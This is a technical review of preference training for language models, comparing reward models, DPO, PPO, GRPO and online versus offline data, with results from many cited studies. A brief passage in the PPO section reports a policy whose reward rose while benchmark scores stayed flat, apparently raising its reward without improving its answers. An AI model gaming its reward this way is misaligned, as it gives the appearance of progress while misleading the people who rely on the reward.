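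Forum votes can also reduce the number of careful labels a team needs. Wang and colleagues took the 72-billion-parameter model already trained on forum votes and trained it further on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. It then told correct from incorrect maths answers with 77.2% accuracy. Without the forum stage, accuracy was 69.9% with HelpSteer2 and 72.8% with 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Adding the forum data therefore improved accuracy on this test more than switching to a dataset with fourteen times as many pairs, though UltraFeedback alone did better on a test of general helpfulness.

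### Forty million public pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that adding preference pairs improved a reward model only when the pairs were curated. They collected 40 million pairs from over 40 public sources. In a test on an early version of the collection, they took a reward model trained on a small, carefully chosen set and added 12 million uncurated pairs. The model did not improve. When they added curated pairs instead, the score rose steadily, with the largest gain in the stage that added the most data.

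The team began its curation by having people check a sample of pairs. They trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it against the human-checked ones. Where its predictions were wrong or uncertain, they searched the pool for similar pairs and had language models label those, with human-checked examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs. They then processed the rest without people. If the best reward model's prediction matched a pair's existing label, they kept the pair, and if not, they used language models to decide. They also filtered pairs with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs.

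A reward model built from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the remaining 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A preliminary version had already outscored that earlier model after training on about 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of its own training data. The choice of base model also made a large difference, since Qwen3 8B averaged only 79.3 after training on the same pairs.

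Many of the 14 million rejected pairs were also usable. The team reversed the labels on those that seemed mislabelled and added them to the training data, which raised the Llama model's average from 85.8 to 88.6.

Differences in consistency may partly explain why uncurated pairs helped in one study and not in the other. Wang and colleagues used a single source, the best of three they had tested, while the Skywork pool mixed dozens of datasets, many of them labelled by language models with different instructions. The Skywork reward model had also trained on good pairs before the 12 million were added, whereas the StackExchange models started with none. Model size may also have mattered, since the Skywork models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues saw little improvement on tests of correctness at 7 billion.

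Liu and colleagues also provide some evidence on the number and quality of labels per pair. In one experiment, several language models voted repeatedly on each pair, and filtering by the result improved the reward model by only 0.1 points. That is what one would expect if the models share their biases. Human checking helped more, but the amount depended heavily on how people did it:

| What annotators had in front of them | Average score |
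|---|---|
| (No new pairs) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

The full protocol produced eight times the gain of a quick reading of the two answers. It must also take longer per pair, and the paper doesn't compare the methods at equal cost. But a team that spends its budget on as many quick judgements as possible is probably making a mistake.

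### More prompts or more answers

A fixed number of labelled answers is more useful when spread over many prompts than when concentrated on a few. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested this for reward models with 11,000 maths questions. In one series they used every question and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40, and in the other they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the total. Both series begin with about 55,000 solutions. With the same number of solutions, the reward model trained on more questions was always better at picking a correct solution from several candidates, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates. Performance rose almost linearly as they added questions.

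These were solutions to maths problems, which the team labelled right or wrong, so the result may not carry over to pairs that depend on taste. But DPO gave much the same result on general data in *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute's report on the model of that name and the source of the preference data used in several studies above. Its team took 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with four answers, and combined the answers to make more pairs. Training on 383,000 pairs, nearly every possible combination, gave about the same average result as training on 64,000, and slightly lower scores on GSM8K and AlpacaEval.

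This isn't surprising, because once a developer knows the order of four answers, the extra pairs mostly repeat it. Only three of the six pairs have the best answer as the chosen one. The other three train the policy towards second- or third-best answers, which Pan and colleagues found less useful.

The Tülu 3 team reports that adding unique prompts noticeably improved results on several benchmarks, and that prompts new to the model worked slightly better than ones it had already seen in SFT. Its final datasets were large for open models of the time, with 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The team chose each mixture for the best average result on its development tests, so the smaller model's dataset leaves out 82,783 pairs that the larger one's includes. New prompts of the wrong kind can evidently lower the average, as Ivison and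 colleagues saw when they added maths prompts to PPO.

### PPO stops improving early

In PPO, extra prompts need no labels, so adding them takes only more computing time. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and used them to train a 9-billion-parameter GLM model. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on maths and coding benchmarks rose quickly at first and then hardly at all.

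Drawing more answers to each prompt had a similar effect. The SFT model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. The table gives the averages after PPO with two sizes of reward model:

| Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

With the larger reward model, using four times as many answers per prompt added 0.1 points. Replacing the smaller reward model with the larger one at four answers per prompt added 1.2 points. Results with GRPO were almost the same. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of open-ended answers, increasing the number of answers to 16 made the policy clearly worse.

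Reward rose while benchmark scores stayed flat, which suggests that the policy was learning to raise its reward in ways that didn't improve its answers. A more accurate reward model might fix that, but more prompts can't. Hou and colleagues also found that PPO improved the policy's results much less than using the reward model to pick the best of several answers, so PPO was probably not making full use of the reward model.

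Larger policies benefited less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. Large policies are harder to improve, and this one was also trained with a reward model much smaller than itself.

More prompts can even hurt performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method of selecting prompts before PPO. When the researchers raised the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50%, the overall result got worse. They suggest that good prompts are scarce, so a larger selection has to include poorer ones.

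### Training on a tenth of the pairs

Several papers report that training on a small part of a dataset gives a better model than training on all of it. Two of these papers used opposite rules to choose the part.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the pairs with the clearest difference between the answers. They argue that errors in labelling most easily reverse the order of two nearly equal answers, and that training on such pairs weakens what the model learns from the rest. Their procedure has five steps:

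1. Train a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset.
2. Compute two margins for every pair. The first is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, according to an existing reward model. The second is the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, comparing the small model after its DPO training with the same model before.
3. Turn each margin into a rough probability that the label is right. Margins below a lower limit count as 0, those above an upper limit count as 1, and the rest fall on a straight line between.
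4. Combine the two probabilities:

\[
p=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}
\]

5. Keep the pairs with the highest \(p\).

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the combined value is 0.97. If they are 0.9 and 0.2, it drops to 0.69, the same as when both are 0.6. A pair therefore needs support from both sources to rank near the top. This matters because the two margins were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback.

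Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the hardest pairs instead. They used a model already trained with DPO and its SFT version to compute the difference between the two answers' log-ratios for every pair, then kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest differences. They argue that easy pairs waste training time, because DPO gives almost no weight to a pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin.

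The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores after DPO. Llama-UltraFeedback has UltraFeedback's prompts with answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Selection rule | Model trained | Dataset | Random 10% | Selected 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margins | Llama 3 8B Base | UltraFeedback | 12.3 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
| Largest margins | Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 22.7 | 30.0 | 28.6 |
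| Largest margins | Llama 3 8B Base | Llama-UltraFeedback | 11.6 | 21.7 | 19.9 |
| Largest margins | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback | 31.5 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| Smallest gaps | Tülu 3 8B SFT | SHP | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Smallest gaps | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
| Smallest gaps | Tülu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Smallest gaps | Tülu 3 8B SFT | RLHFlow | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

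The random samples best show whether the number of pairs matters, because they contain about the same proportion of bad labels as the full datasets. In seven of the eight rows, the full dataset beat a random tenth of it by 0.2 to 8.3 points, so more pairs of the same quality usually helped, though sometimes only slightly. A selected tenth did as well as the full dataset or better, so the full datasets must also contain many pairs that add little or do harm.

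Skywork was the exception. A random tenth beat the full set there, which label noise can't explain. The same thing happened on a larger scale when Deng and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model won 46.5% of comparisons after training on 2,000 random pairs and 36.8% after training on the full set. The most likely cause is that the full run went on too long. They trained for two passes over the data whatever its size, so the full set produced many more updates. Some of the advantage of a selected tenth may also come from shorter training, and a full run with better settings might remove that part of the advantage.

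The two rules are hard to reconcile. Qi and colleagues assume in their argument that gaps are positive, but they sort by the actual value, so they first keep the pairs where the selecting model disagrees with the label. Deng and colleagues tested nearly the same choice. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative log-ratio margins won 37% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval, compared with 83% when trained on random pairs.

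The difference may come from the models used to select the pairs. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a sample of the same dataset, so a strongly negative margin probably meant a label that contradicted most of the others. Qi and colleagues used a model trained elsewhere, and its disagreements with the labels may have come more from differences between datasets than from wrong labels. Qi and colleagues' gains over the full set are also small, and two of the four are 0.1 points or less, too little to show that hard pairs are better. Zhang and colleagues, who kept the middle range for each model, beat the full set as well. Since three such different rules all did so, the full datasets, as usually trained on, seem not very hard to beat.

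The case for a small subset is weaker for reward models. On three of four datasets, Qi and colleagues got a better reward model from the full set than from their selected tenth. The largest loss was in reasoning on the Skywork data, where accuracy was 83.5% with all 77,000 pairs, 61.4% with the selected tenth and 63.4% with a random tenth. But on SHP, the overall score was 70.6% with a tenth of the 385,000 pairs and 70.1% with all of them. Wang and colleagues similarly found that correctness needed far more data than taste.

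### What labels cost

Selecting a tenth of a dataset doesn't reduce the cost of labelling it, because both rules start from labelled pairs. It does shorten training, but scoring all the pairs takes up some of the time saved. On the Skywork data, scoring, selecting and training took 83 minutes in total, compared with 126 minutes for training on every pair.

Labels can cost far more than DPO training. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that Meta had probably spent $10–20 million or more on human preference data for Llama 3.1. This is an informed guess based on Llama 2 figures and rumours, and it covers only the final model. He doesn't say how many labels Meta bought, so the price per label can't be calculated.

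AI labels are much cheaper. The Tülu 3 team spent about $10,000 on GPT-4o labels, roughly a thousandth of the low end of Lambert's estimate. If that covers the 271,409 pairs for the smaller model, each pair cost about four cents. By comparison, DPO training for that model took ten hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

Using a cheaper judge made little difference. The team had five language models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ran DPO on each set of labels. The average score was 57.3 with GPT-4o, 56.9 with GPT-4o Mini and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can run on their own hardware. At these prices a developer can afford to label far more pairs than it will use, so it will probably run out of good prompts before it runs out of money for labelling.

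## Whether the model being trained wrote the answers

Switching from DPO to PPO changes the training data as well as the algorithm, because PPO trains the model on its own new answers instead of a fixed set of preference pairs. The small lead that Ivison and colleagues measured for PPO could therefore come from its update rule, the new answers, or the separate reward model that scores them.

One way to separate these causes is to run DPO on new answers too. In online DPO, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or an automatic check picks a better and a worse one, and the developer applies the usual DPO loss to them. If online DPO does as well as PPO or GRPO, most of the gap between the algorithms comes from their data.

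### Answers in neither column

A preference file has a column of chosen answers and a column of rejected ones, and the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of those answers. In this example, the warm and blunt answers from earlier have rewards of 2 and 1, \(\beta\) is 1, and there is also an off-topic answer that no annotator has compared with anything. The table shows two policies with the same DPO loss.

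| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm answer | 45% | 65.8% | 14.6% |
| Blunt answer | 45% | 24.2% | 5.4% |
| Off-topic answer | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| DPO loss when the annotator chose the warm answer | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Both policies make the warm answer 2.7 times as likely as the blunt one, as the two rewards imply, so they have the same loss. But policy B goes off topic four times out of five. PPO computes its KL penalty on answers the policy has just written, so policy B's penalty would be about 14 times policy A's.

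Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that more than one policy can minimise the DPO loss. Given one such policy, another can reduce its probabilities for all the answers in the data to a given prompt by the same factor, spread the remaining probability over other answers in any way, and still minimise the loss.

The loss permits policy B without pushing the model towards it, but the way real models train can provide that push. As Lambert's lecture pointed out, the probability of the chosen answer often falls during DPO, and any probability the two columns lose must go to answers outside them. Kim and colleagues show that an update raises a single answer's probability only if the answer wins more often in the labels than the policy implies. An answer that wins 80% of its comparisons will lose probability if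 the policy implies 90%. Similar answers also affect one another. When the team trained a model on one pair, an answer resembling the chosen one became more likely too, but when they trained on many pairs, the probability of many chosen answers fell.

Xu, Fu and colleagues had raised the same concern a year earlier in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, using preference pairs that covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered answer from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some uncovered answers, but the KL penalty kept the policy away from them.

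They also gave a proof that DPO allows solutions that PPO rules out. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, objected that the proof needs annotators who prefer one answer with complete certainty, which under the Bradley-Terry formula requires an infinite reward. They proved a similar result for ordinary, finite rewards, using the idea of coverage. Coverage measures how well the answers in the data represent the answers a policy might give. If the reference model wrote the data, a policy \(\pi\) is covered when

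\[
\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C
\]

for some reasonably small \(C\). In the example, the largest ratio is 1.5 for policy A and 8 for policy B. Song and colleagues show that DPO and IPO can be sure of reaching the best policy only if the bound holds for every possible policy. For a policy that always went off topic, the ratio would be 10. With real text, the reference model may give some answers a probability of one in a billion, and \(C\) would then have to be at least a billion. Online reinforcement learning needs the bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, because its penalty excludes the rest.

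This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often DPO fails on real data. It does suggest a repair that needs no extra labelling. The paper's method, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and computes a KL penalty on new answers from the model being trained. HyPO did better than DPO at summarising Reddit posts and on AlpacaEval 2, so new answers can be useful even if nobody labels or scores them.

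### The 2024 experiments

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with ordinary DPO and an iterative version of DPO. In each round of the iterative version, the latest model wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them, except for programming problems, where the labels came from tests. The table gives an independent reward model's score for dialogue, the share of safe answers for safety, and the share of problems solved for programming.

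| Task | Model | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety (SafeRLHF) | Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming (APPS) | Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition programming (CodeContests) | Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In dialogue, new answers closed 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. In safety, they closed all of it, although the PPO model's answers were considerably more helpful. DPO's 95.8% in safety also depended on how the reference model and the pairs were prepared. With a reference model trained on different data and no filtering of the pairs, DPO reached 55.4%. Fine-tuning the reference model on safe answers from the preference data raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe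 raised it to 95.8%.

DPO did much worse than PPO on the programming tasks, but the comparison is less informative than the gap suggests. The ordinary DPO model wrote meaningless code, so its training had probably collapsed. Iterative DPO wasn't fully on-policy on APPS, because the model often failed to write a correct program in five attempts, and the team then used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. PPO did well only after tuning. With small batches and none of the team's refinements, it solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the SFT model.

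*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used IPO for every main run, so the loss stayed the same. The policies were T5 models, mostly with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the original pairs and judged the final policies in place of human annotators. The offline runs trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's new answers.

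On all four datasets, the online runs reached a higher peak than the offline ones, and they generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The team tried several settings for offline training but only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap. The online runs used more compute, and the team didn't correct for this.

They then tested what made the new answers useful. In the most revealing test, they saved every pair from an online run and trained on the pairs in shuffled order. Training in the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, but the shuffled pairs produced a policy hardly better than one trained on the ordinary offline pairs, except on the Chatbot Arena data. The shuffled and online runs used the same prompts, answers and labels, so a more varied set of answers can't explain the online advantage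 by itself. Timing also matters, because a pair is most useful while the policy still writes similar answers. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers didn't have to be perfectly up to date.

This is consistent with the theory of coverage, which uses the word "coverage" differently. Tang and colleagues covered the online runs' answers by giving the offline runs the same ones. Song and colleagues' coverage condition for DPO applies to every answer that any policy could give, and no dataset of practical size comes close to meeting it.

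High-quality answers didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues built pairs from answers by a fully trained online policy, which were much better than the SFT model's own, but offline training on them barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better. This fits Geng and colleagues' two failed datasets, in which much larger models wrote both answers. But Geng and colleagues also got good results with small models' answers, so off-policy pairs can work well.

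The loss also affects how much timing matters. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better answer in each pair, training on the shuffled data gave about the same results as online training. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters.

### When new answers make little difference

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the benefit of on-policy data depends on how far the model has to move from its starting behaviour. Suppose a model writes answers of about 200 words and the annotators want 20. A fixed file of its answers would contain almost nothing that short. In an online run, the model might start with answers of 150 to 250 words and learn that 150 is better. Its next answers would be a little shorter, and some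 of the later ones would be close to 20 words. If the annotators had wanted 200 words, the original file would have contained plenty of good examples.

The team ran almost this experiment, once with a reward for short answers and once with a reward for answers of average length. They varied how many answers the policy wrote before the next refresh, while keeping the size of each update the same. With the reward for short answers, PPO improved faster when the answers were refreshed more often. With the reward for average length, the frequency hardly mattered. The pattern was the same for two other online methods, apart from some unstable runs. In a more realistic test, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model of human preferences, using older answers lowered the reward.

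Reusing recent answers does not always do harm. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each answer as with one, probably because its limit on the probability ratio stops an answer from contributing once the policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. A method that imitates the best of several answers has no such limit. Two updates per answer improved its results, but many more made them worse.

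These results may explain why PPO's lead was small in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. If the SFT model already wrote fairly good answers to general prompts, the policy needed to change only a little. Their largest gains from PPO were in coding, where good answers may have been rarer.

### How often to refresh the answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta provide the most direct evidence in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They used one copy of the model to write answers and trained another. Every \(s\) updates, they copied the trained weights to the copy that wrote the answers. Setting \(s\) to 1 gives online DPO, and never copying the weights gives offline DPO on answers from the starting model. Anything in between is semi-online.

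They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained separate models for mathematics and for general chat. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair had a correct solution and an incorrect one. The chat prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The team also trained models with GRPO, using the same two sources of reward.

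The first three results columns show accuracy on mathematics tests. GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers, and those scores are corrected for length. GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard answers shown here.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
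| DPO, copied every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | | |
| DPO, copied every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, copied every 5 updates | | | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Comparing GRPO only with offline DPO overstates how much the algorithm matters, because GRPO also trains on new answers written by the model being trained. GRPO beats offline DPO by 4.4 points on Math500, 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.1 on Arena-Hard. Online DPO, which also trains on new answers, matches GRPO on Math500 and NuminaMath and beats it by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, online DPO closes 76% of the gap, and GRPO's remaining lead depends on the judge, because GPT-4 Turbo preferred online DPO. The AMC23 scores add little evidence because their standard errors are about five points.

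In the mathematics runs, copying the weights every 100 updates worked as well as copying them after every update, as we would expect from Tang and colleagues' results with mild shuffling. In the chat runs, the team found that copying every 100 updates was too unstable with their settings. Copying every ten updates also gave a much lower Arena-Hard score than copying every five, at least with GPT-4o as the judge.

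Offline DPO was at a disadvantage because it learned from fewer different answers, as well as older ones. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts for 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes over the prompts. The online model wrote new answers on each pass, while the offline model reused one fixed set. The team chose each run's best checkpoint on separate prompts, which limits the damage from overfitting, but some of the gap may still come from the number of different answers. Tang and colleagues' shuffled runs did not have this disadvantage and still did worse than online training.

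Changes to the loss made little difference once the model was training on answers it had newly generated. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding an SFT term, pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses, but none of these improved results substantially. Changing the prompts had a far larger effect. Online DPO on mathematics problems raised the Math500 score from 47.4 to 58.7, while online DPO on chat prompts lowered it to 35.0. Training on both kinds of prompt together gave 57.3, and the model's AlpacaEval 2 score was slightly higher than with chat prompts alone.

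The experiments cover only one 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been through post-training, and they include GRPO but not PPO. But they suggest that much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage over DPO comes from training on answers the model wrote recently.

### Why judging might be easier than writing

It isn't obvious in theory why online training should work better than training the policy directly on the original preference pairs. The reward model gets all its information about preferences from those pairs, and passing data through a model can lose information but not add any. The answers that the policy writes also contain no new facts about what people like.

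Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, it doesn't matter whether the model being trained wrote the answers. Online and offline methods reach the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent exactly the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. This holds for any number of preference pairs, whatever they cover. Any advantage one method has in practice must therefore come from at least one of these conditions failing.

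Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Suppose annotators like summaries that mention everyone in a story. A model might need few examples to learn to check for missing names, but writing a fluent summary that includes them all is harder. DPO has to learn to write such summaries directly from the pairs, because its reward is a function of the policy's own probabilities. With an online method, the reward model first learns the simple rule, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that satisfies it. This search is easier because it covers only policies that are best under some simple rule, leaving out the many complicated policies that also fit the pairs.

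One of Tang and colleagues' results supports the first half of this argument. Their preference models ranked about 70% to 90% of the training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size, used as judges, peaked at about 70%. But an offline policy's ranking accuracy had little relation to the quality of its answers.

Swamy and colleagues used DPO for both online and offline training to separate the effects of data and algorithm. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, and trained the reward models on the same pairs and from the same SFT checkpoint as the offline policies. They report evidence that three other explanations don't fully account for the gap between online and offline training: closer control of the KL divergence, a computational benefit from sampling, and the wider range of data that a reward model can use. They don't claim to have ruled these out entirely,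 and they describe their own explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. Swamy also co-wrote the earlier paper on coverage. The later results narrow what that paper's theory can explain, because the theory relies partly on control of the KL divergence.

The argument about judging also can't fully explain the Meta results. The offline and online runs used the same reward model for chat and the same automatic check for mathematics, so both benefited from an easier judging task. The difference between them must come mainly from the answers. A reward model that judges well seems to help most when the answers are recent.

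### Paying for new answers

Writing and scoring new answers takes computing time, and semi-online training makes this work easier to schedule. Between the times when the weights are copied, separate processors can write all the answers in parallel without waiting for the next training update. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to matter most for large models, but they don't report how much time it saved.

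Another approach is to write answers for fewer prompts. *OPTune* (2024) generates new answers only for the prompts whose current answers have the lowest rewards. DOTA, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), instead looks for prompts that would change the policy most. Computing the size of a pair's DPO update normally requires both the policy and the reference model. The two models stay close together in online training, so DOTA estimates this size from the policy's probabilities for the two answers alone. DOTA selects prompts before generating the full set of answers, whereas the selection rule in *Less is More* needs finished, scored pairs.

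The DOTA team reports that this cut the computation for generating answers and training on them to a third of what online training on every prompt required, with no loss of performance across 13 tasks. They tested it on Llama 3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using prompts from UltraChat and HH-RLHF.

The selection rule may not deserve all the credit, since training on a random third of the prompts would also save about two-thirds of the work. In the earlier experiments with fixed datasets, a random tenth of the pairs sometimes did nearly as well as the full set. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection in online DPO, and casts doubt on whether choosing data carefully helps modern models much. The fairest test of DOTA is therefore to compare it with training on randomly chosen prompts, using the same amount of computation.

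## How rounds of fine-tuning and preference training are organised

Online DPO can refresh a model's answers every few updates because a reward model or a program labels them immediately. Human annotators need days or weeks, so a laboratory that wants people's opinions of its current model works in rounds. It has to decide how to combine SFT with preference training within a round and what to keep from earlier rounds.

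### One round of Llama 3

Meta's report on Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a loop that the company ran six times:

1. Annotators hold conversations with the newest models. At each turn they see two answers from two different models, pick one, and rate their preference on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". For some prompts they also improve the chosen answer, by editing it or by telling the model what to change.
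2. Meta trains a reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, leaving out pairs rated at the two lowest levels.
3. The best current model writes 10 to 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model selects one. This is rejection sampling.
4. Meta runs SFT on the selected answers, together with synthetic examples for skills such as coding and a small amount of data curated by people.
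5. Meta trains the SFT model with DPO, mainly on the latest batches of comparisons.
6. At the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta averages the weights of models that it trained with different data or settings.

The resulting models supply answers for the next round of comparisons.

In each round, Meta trained both the reward model and the SFT model from the pretrained checkpoint rather than from the previous round's model. Improvements carried over through the data, because a better model generated better answers for the next SFT stage and the set of preference comparisons kept growing.

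The reward model trains on all the comparisons in that file, old and new, while DPO trains mostly on recent ones. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding with shuffled data that a pair is most useful to the policy while the policy still writes similar answers. A reward model has to score answers of every kind, so old comparisons are still useful to it.

One of Meta's two changes to the DPO loss was to exclude the special tokens that mark the start of a message or the end of an answer. Both answers in a pair contain these tokens, so DPO would otherwise try to both raise and lower the probability of the same token. Meta thinks this conflict is why some of its models repeated the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

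Meta also added an SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, to keep that answer's probability from falling. If two policies have the same DPO loss, the one more likely to write the chosen answer has the lower combined loss.

Other evidence for the SFT term is weak. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial improvement when they added an SFT term to online DPO, and Gorbatovski and colleagues got much better results from ORPO once they removed its SFT term from the preference stage. But ORPO's SFT term has a much larger weight, and Meta wanted the term for stability more than for higher scores.

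Meta also tried PPO. It reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, but gives no scores with that claim.

### Anthropic, Llama 2 and Nemotron-4

Two years earlier, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic retrained their reward models and policies about once a week on fresh human comparisons. Each new policy started from the same initial model. Their reward models had been unreliable for high-scoring answers because the early data contained too few answers of that quality, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

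*Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of the model, which Meta built as its annotators delivered more than 1.4 million comparisons. Up to the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt and Meta fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward. Meta also trained the smaller models on these selected answers. After the fourth version, Meta applied PPO to the model produced by rejection sampling. A PPO run on the largest model took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours.

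Rejection sampling takes all its answers from the model as it was at the start of a round, while PPO takes them from a policy that changes with each update. Meta notes that repeating the rounds reduces this difference. A team that already works in short rounds therefore has less to gain from switching to an online algorithm.

Llama 2's reward models also used the strength of each preference. Meta subtracted a margin \(m\) from the gap between the rewards, and made it larger for pairs that annotators found easy to separate:

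\[
\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_A-r_B-m)
\]

If the warm answer has a reward of 2 and the blunt one a reward of 1, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the rewards apart for longer when the preference is clear. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew. At least in this case, more data made a change to the loss unnecessary.

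Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B went through two SFT stages and four rounds of preference training, according to Interconnects, with synthetic data replacing much of the human data. The first preference round used DPO. The other three used a variant called reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), and each started from the previous round's model.

DPO uses only the fact that one answer won. RPO also uses how far apart a reward model scores the two answers. Let \(m_\theta\) be the policy's usual DPO margin, \(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)\). Apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, the loss is

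\[
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=-p\log\sigma(m_\theta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m_\theta),\qquad p=\sigma\big(\eta(r_w-r_l)\big)
\]

where \(\eta\) sets the scale of the rewards. If \(p\) were 1, this would be the DPO loss. With \(\eta\) at 1 and rewards of 2 and 1, \(p\) is 0.73 and the loss is lowest when the margin is exactly 1. For two nearly equal answers with rewards of 1.1 and 1, the best margin is only 0.1. IPO also has a target, but it is the same for every pair.

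RPO should therefore do less damage when the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one. However, it depends on the reward model's scores, so if the reward model overrates an answer, the training target will be wrong.

| Recipe | Rounds | Preference data | Algorithm | Where a round starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | about weekly | fresh human comparisons | PPO | the same initial model |
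| Llama 2, 2023 | 5 | 1.4 million human comparisons, in batches | rejection sampling, with PPO added at the end | the base model |
| Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | 2 of SFT, 4 of preferences | largely synthetic | DPO, then RPO | the previous model |
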